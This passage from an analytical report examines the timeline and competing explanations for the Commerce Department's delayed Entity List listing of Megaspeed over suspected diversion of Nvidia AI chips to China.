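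The milder title is closer to what the government has established, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Megaspeed over a risk of diversion, not proof that it had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The press release, which Targeted News Service also carried, opens by saying that for "nearly two years" Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI technology from Nvidia and became its largest customer in Southeast Asia. Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in 2023 and stopped selling to it in June or October 2025, so the two years must fall roughly between those dates. Lutnick became commerce secretary in February 2025, more than halfway through that period. The largest orders may still have come after he took office, since GB300 systems, which Megaspeed ordered, did not reach any customer until July 2025.

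Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, was already a critic of Lutnick and of the administration. The group says on its website that Trump's trade agenda "serves only himself and his billionaire allies". In June 2026, its *New Report Exposes Conflicts of Interest in Trump’s Department of Commerce* reported that 30 of about 110 senior Trump appointees at Commerce had significant conflicts of interest. The group also counted more than 800 businesses with ties to Lutnick, most of them from his decades running the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, according to Common Dreams' *Putting 'Americans at Risk,' 1-in-4 Trump Commerce Department Officials Have Glaring Conflicts*. The count shows how many conflicts are possible, but not whether any of them affected Megaspeed. The group's hostility doesn't make its charge of delay wrong either, because anyone can check the main dates.

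### What "mishandled" could mean

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had made a similar charge in more detail two weeks earlier. In a letter to Lutnick, published on 16 November in the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she accused his department of refusing to close the loophole for renting chips abroad. She also wrote that the department had resisted the Treasury, State and Defense Departments over Megaspeed "despite multiple warnings over many months", and had suspended its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it.

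Her accusation about the loophole was out of date when she published it, because BIS had announced its rule on overseas data centers the day before. Her claim about the other departments had more support. Bessent had said on television that they had wanted a listing for months, and Trump conceded on the day of her letter that Lutnick "might have delayed" it.

Cantwell's account of the investigation is the weakest part of her argument. She wrote that the suspension enabled Megaspeed "to continue to acquire advanced AI chips", but Megaspeed was also free to buy chips while Commerce was actively investigating. Only a license requirement could have restricted its purchases.

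The charge of delay is therefore stronger when it concerns the listing than when it concerns the investigation.

### The Just Security timeline

A day after Public Citizen published its timeline, the online law and security journal Just Security published one with a wider scope. In *Nvidia Chips to China*, Lee (2026) asks what Trump administration officials knew and when, and aims to cover the administration's warnings, actions and "inactions". Public Citizen blames one department in its title, whereas Lee's question applies equally to the White House and to the departments that say they wanted the listing.

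The wider question is more useful for settling the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick. If the Treasury knew enough to favor a listing for months, it also knew enough to propose one, to the extent the rules allowed. A history that covered only Commerce could leave out the Treasury's opportunity to act.

In 2024, Commerce suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips, long before senior officials reportedly learned of the relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. The two subjects became entangled in November, but the case for a listing depended on the suspected diversion. Measuring the delay from Rubio's memo about the relationship would therefore make Commerce look quicker than it was.

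Both titles limit the question to the Trump administration, though the inquiry opened under Biden. Public Trust Tracker's record starts in 2024 and lists 35 events from 78 sources. It marks events sourced to unnamed officials as allegations and places the case at "Reported", the first of its five stages. Those labels are useful because the length of the delay depends on which events one accepts.

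### Measuring the delay

BIS filed the listing on 23 November 2026. The wait for it was between 18 days and almost three years, depending on the starting date.

| Starting point | Time until the listing | Evidence for the starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce opens its inquiry, 2024 | Nearly 23 to nearly 35 months | Official joint statement |
| BIS carries out the end-use check, 24 June 2025 | 17 months, less a day | Official statements by the United States and Singapore |
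| Trump first approves action, May 2026 | About six months | Unnamed sources |
| Trump approves action again, 5 November 2026 | 18 days | Unnamed sources |

The first figure is a range because the joint statement published by the Department of Justice gives only the year. The year is reliable, since the testimony of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, supports it. But measuring the delay from that year is harsh, because investigators can open a case on suspicion alone and part of the wait occurred under the Biden administration.

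The end-use check is a fairer starting point for measuring any delay, because by then Commerce had asked for Nvidia's records and questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. The results are still unpublished. If the agents had found every chip where it belonged, Commerce would have had a good reason to wait, but it has never said they did.

Caputo and Curi reported the two approvals in Axios, relying on six unnamed sources. They gave no day in May for the first approval, so the wait from it was between 176 and 206 days. The next day, *Trump's Commerce Secretary Reportedly Blocked Crackdown on Suspected Nvidia Chip Smuggling* (Puri, 2026) repeated the account of three approvals, but it doesn't independently confirm them. It is also unclear whether Trump approved a listing or a wider rule in May.

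These two dates and the official ones measure different delays. The time since the end-use check shows how quickly Commerce acted on its own evidence. The accusation that Lutnick defied the president depends more on how quickly Commerce obeyed him after an approval.

If Trump's approval on 5 November was the first clear order to list Megaspeed, Commerce carried it out in eighteen days, which is quick by the standards of the export rules. The End-User Review Committee has 30 days just to vote on a proposal. To show that Lutnick stalled, his critics need to rely on the May approval or the months of lobbying by other departments.

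The official dates show what Commerce knew, but Lutnick himself may not have known it. A better date for him is 13 October 2025, when Senator Cotton addressed a public letter about Megaspeed to him, a little over 13 months before the listing. Lutnick may not have read the letter closely, but after that he could not reasonably say that nobody had told him of the suspicions.

### How long other companies waited

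No published figures show how long BIS usually takes to list a company after opening a case. An average would be hard to compile because the notices announcing new listings do not normally include the date the investigation began. It is therefore unclear whether seventeen months after an end-use check is slow or ordinary for the agency.

The only available comparison is with other companies that waited through the same freeze on listings. Megaspeed was in the first group added when listings resumed on 23 November, while DeepSeek and ChangXin Memory Technologies, two of the companies whose listings Commerce had reportedly held back, were not.

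Megaspeed therefore waited less time than some other companies that officials had flagged. This counts against the idea that Commerce singled it out for protection, at least after October 2025, but not against the broader complaint that Commerce had stopped using the list. Megaspeed might also have waited longer without the scandal over Jensen Huang.

### The criminal inquiry as a defense

A criminal investigation can be a legitimate reason to hold back a listing, because a public announcement may lead suspects to move hardware or destroy records. Megaspeed had known of the American investigators' interest since the end-use check, but a listing could still have alerted suppliers or customers who did not know that investigators were interested in them.

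The defense is weaker because BIS later listed Megaspeed while the criminal case was still open. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reported the day after the listing that the American and Singaporean investigations were both continuing. An open investigation evidently did not rule out a listing in November 2026, so anyone relying on this defense has to explain what had changed since 2025. Prosecutors might have asked Commerce to wait and later withdrawn the request, but the Justice Department's reported request was to pause Commerce's inquiry. The Justice Department also has no seat on the End-User Review Committee, so it could have asked for a delay but not voted for one.

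Commerce has stated the facts behind this defense without making the argument. Its joint statement with the Justice Department says that prosecutors took the lead after the end-use check, but it does not mention the Entity List. 吳 (2026), *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度*, published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, treated the statement as a rebuttal of reports that Commerce had delayed the listing. That reading is too generous to Commerce, because a chronology of the investigation doesn't explain why the listing was missing. BIS filed the listing a week after the statement. If officials were already preparing it when they issued the statement, they had good reason not to argue that the criminal case prevented it.

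Commerce's other replies concern its dealings with Nvidia. A spokesperson said the department was "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker. 黃 reported that a Commerce official also denied that senior officials had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case. Both replies could be true even if the department had held back a listing for a year.

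### Nvidia's cutoff as a defense

Commerce could also argue that a listing was less urgent because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to the joint statement, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The statement includes this as one event in the chronology and does not claim that it made a listing unnecessary.

Such a claim would be hard to reconcile with Teter's testimony that Nvidia decided in October 2025 to block Megaspeed and did not tell the government. If he is right, Commerce can't have relied on the cutoff when Nvidia made it. Commerce must have known by November 2026, when it mentioned the cutoff in the joint statement, but the statement does not include the date it found out. If Commerce found out within weeks, the defense would be reasonable for direct sales. If it found out a year later, the cutoff would have been lucky for the department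 but not a reason for its decision.

A "no sell" list is also a private company's policy. The company can change it at any time, and it did not bind the server makers. Commerce knew Megaspeed might be buying from the server makers, because it had asked Nvidia about indirect sales in May 2025.

### The president's trade policy as a defense

The trade truce with China best explains a good part of the delay. The president is entitled to decide that keeping a truce matters more than listing one company, and a commerce secretary who follows that decision is doing his job. Trump made this argument on 16 November.

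Commerce has not made this argument about Megaspeed on the record. Lutnick made a similar argument about a different measure in April, when he told the Senate that the affiliates rule was part of the balance of the trade agreement. The warning that restrictions would "start a trade war" comes from unnamed sources' accounts of the Oval Office meeting. Commerce may be reluctant to use the argument because it would have to admit that it had held back the listing.

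The truce also cannot account for the whole 17 months. Trump and Xi agreed on it at the end of October 2025, four months after the end-use check, and BIS was still adding companies to the list that month. The later freeze on listings does not explain the delay during those four months, but the pause that the Justice Department reportedly requested may explain some of it.

The defense that Lutnick was following the president's policy is strongest from November 2025 to May 2026, since a freeze on listings fits what he told Congress and no source reports that Trump had ordered an exception. After that, the defense depends on accounts from unnamed sources. If Trump approved a listing in May and did not change his mind, the defense fails for the next six months, because the president's policy was then to go ahead with the listing. If Lutnick persuaded him to hold off, as one account of their private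 meeting suggests, the defense also covers most of those months.
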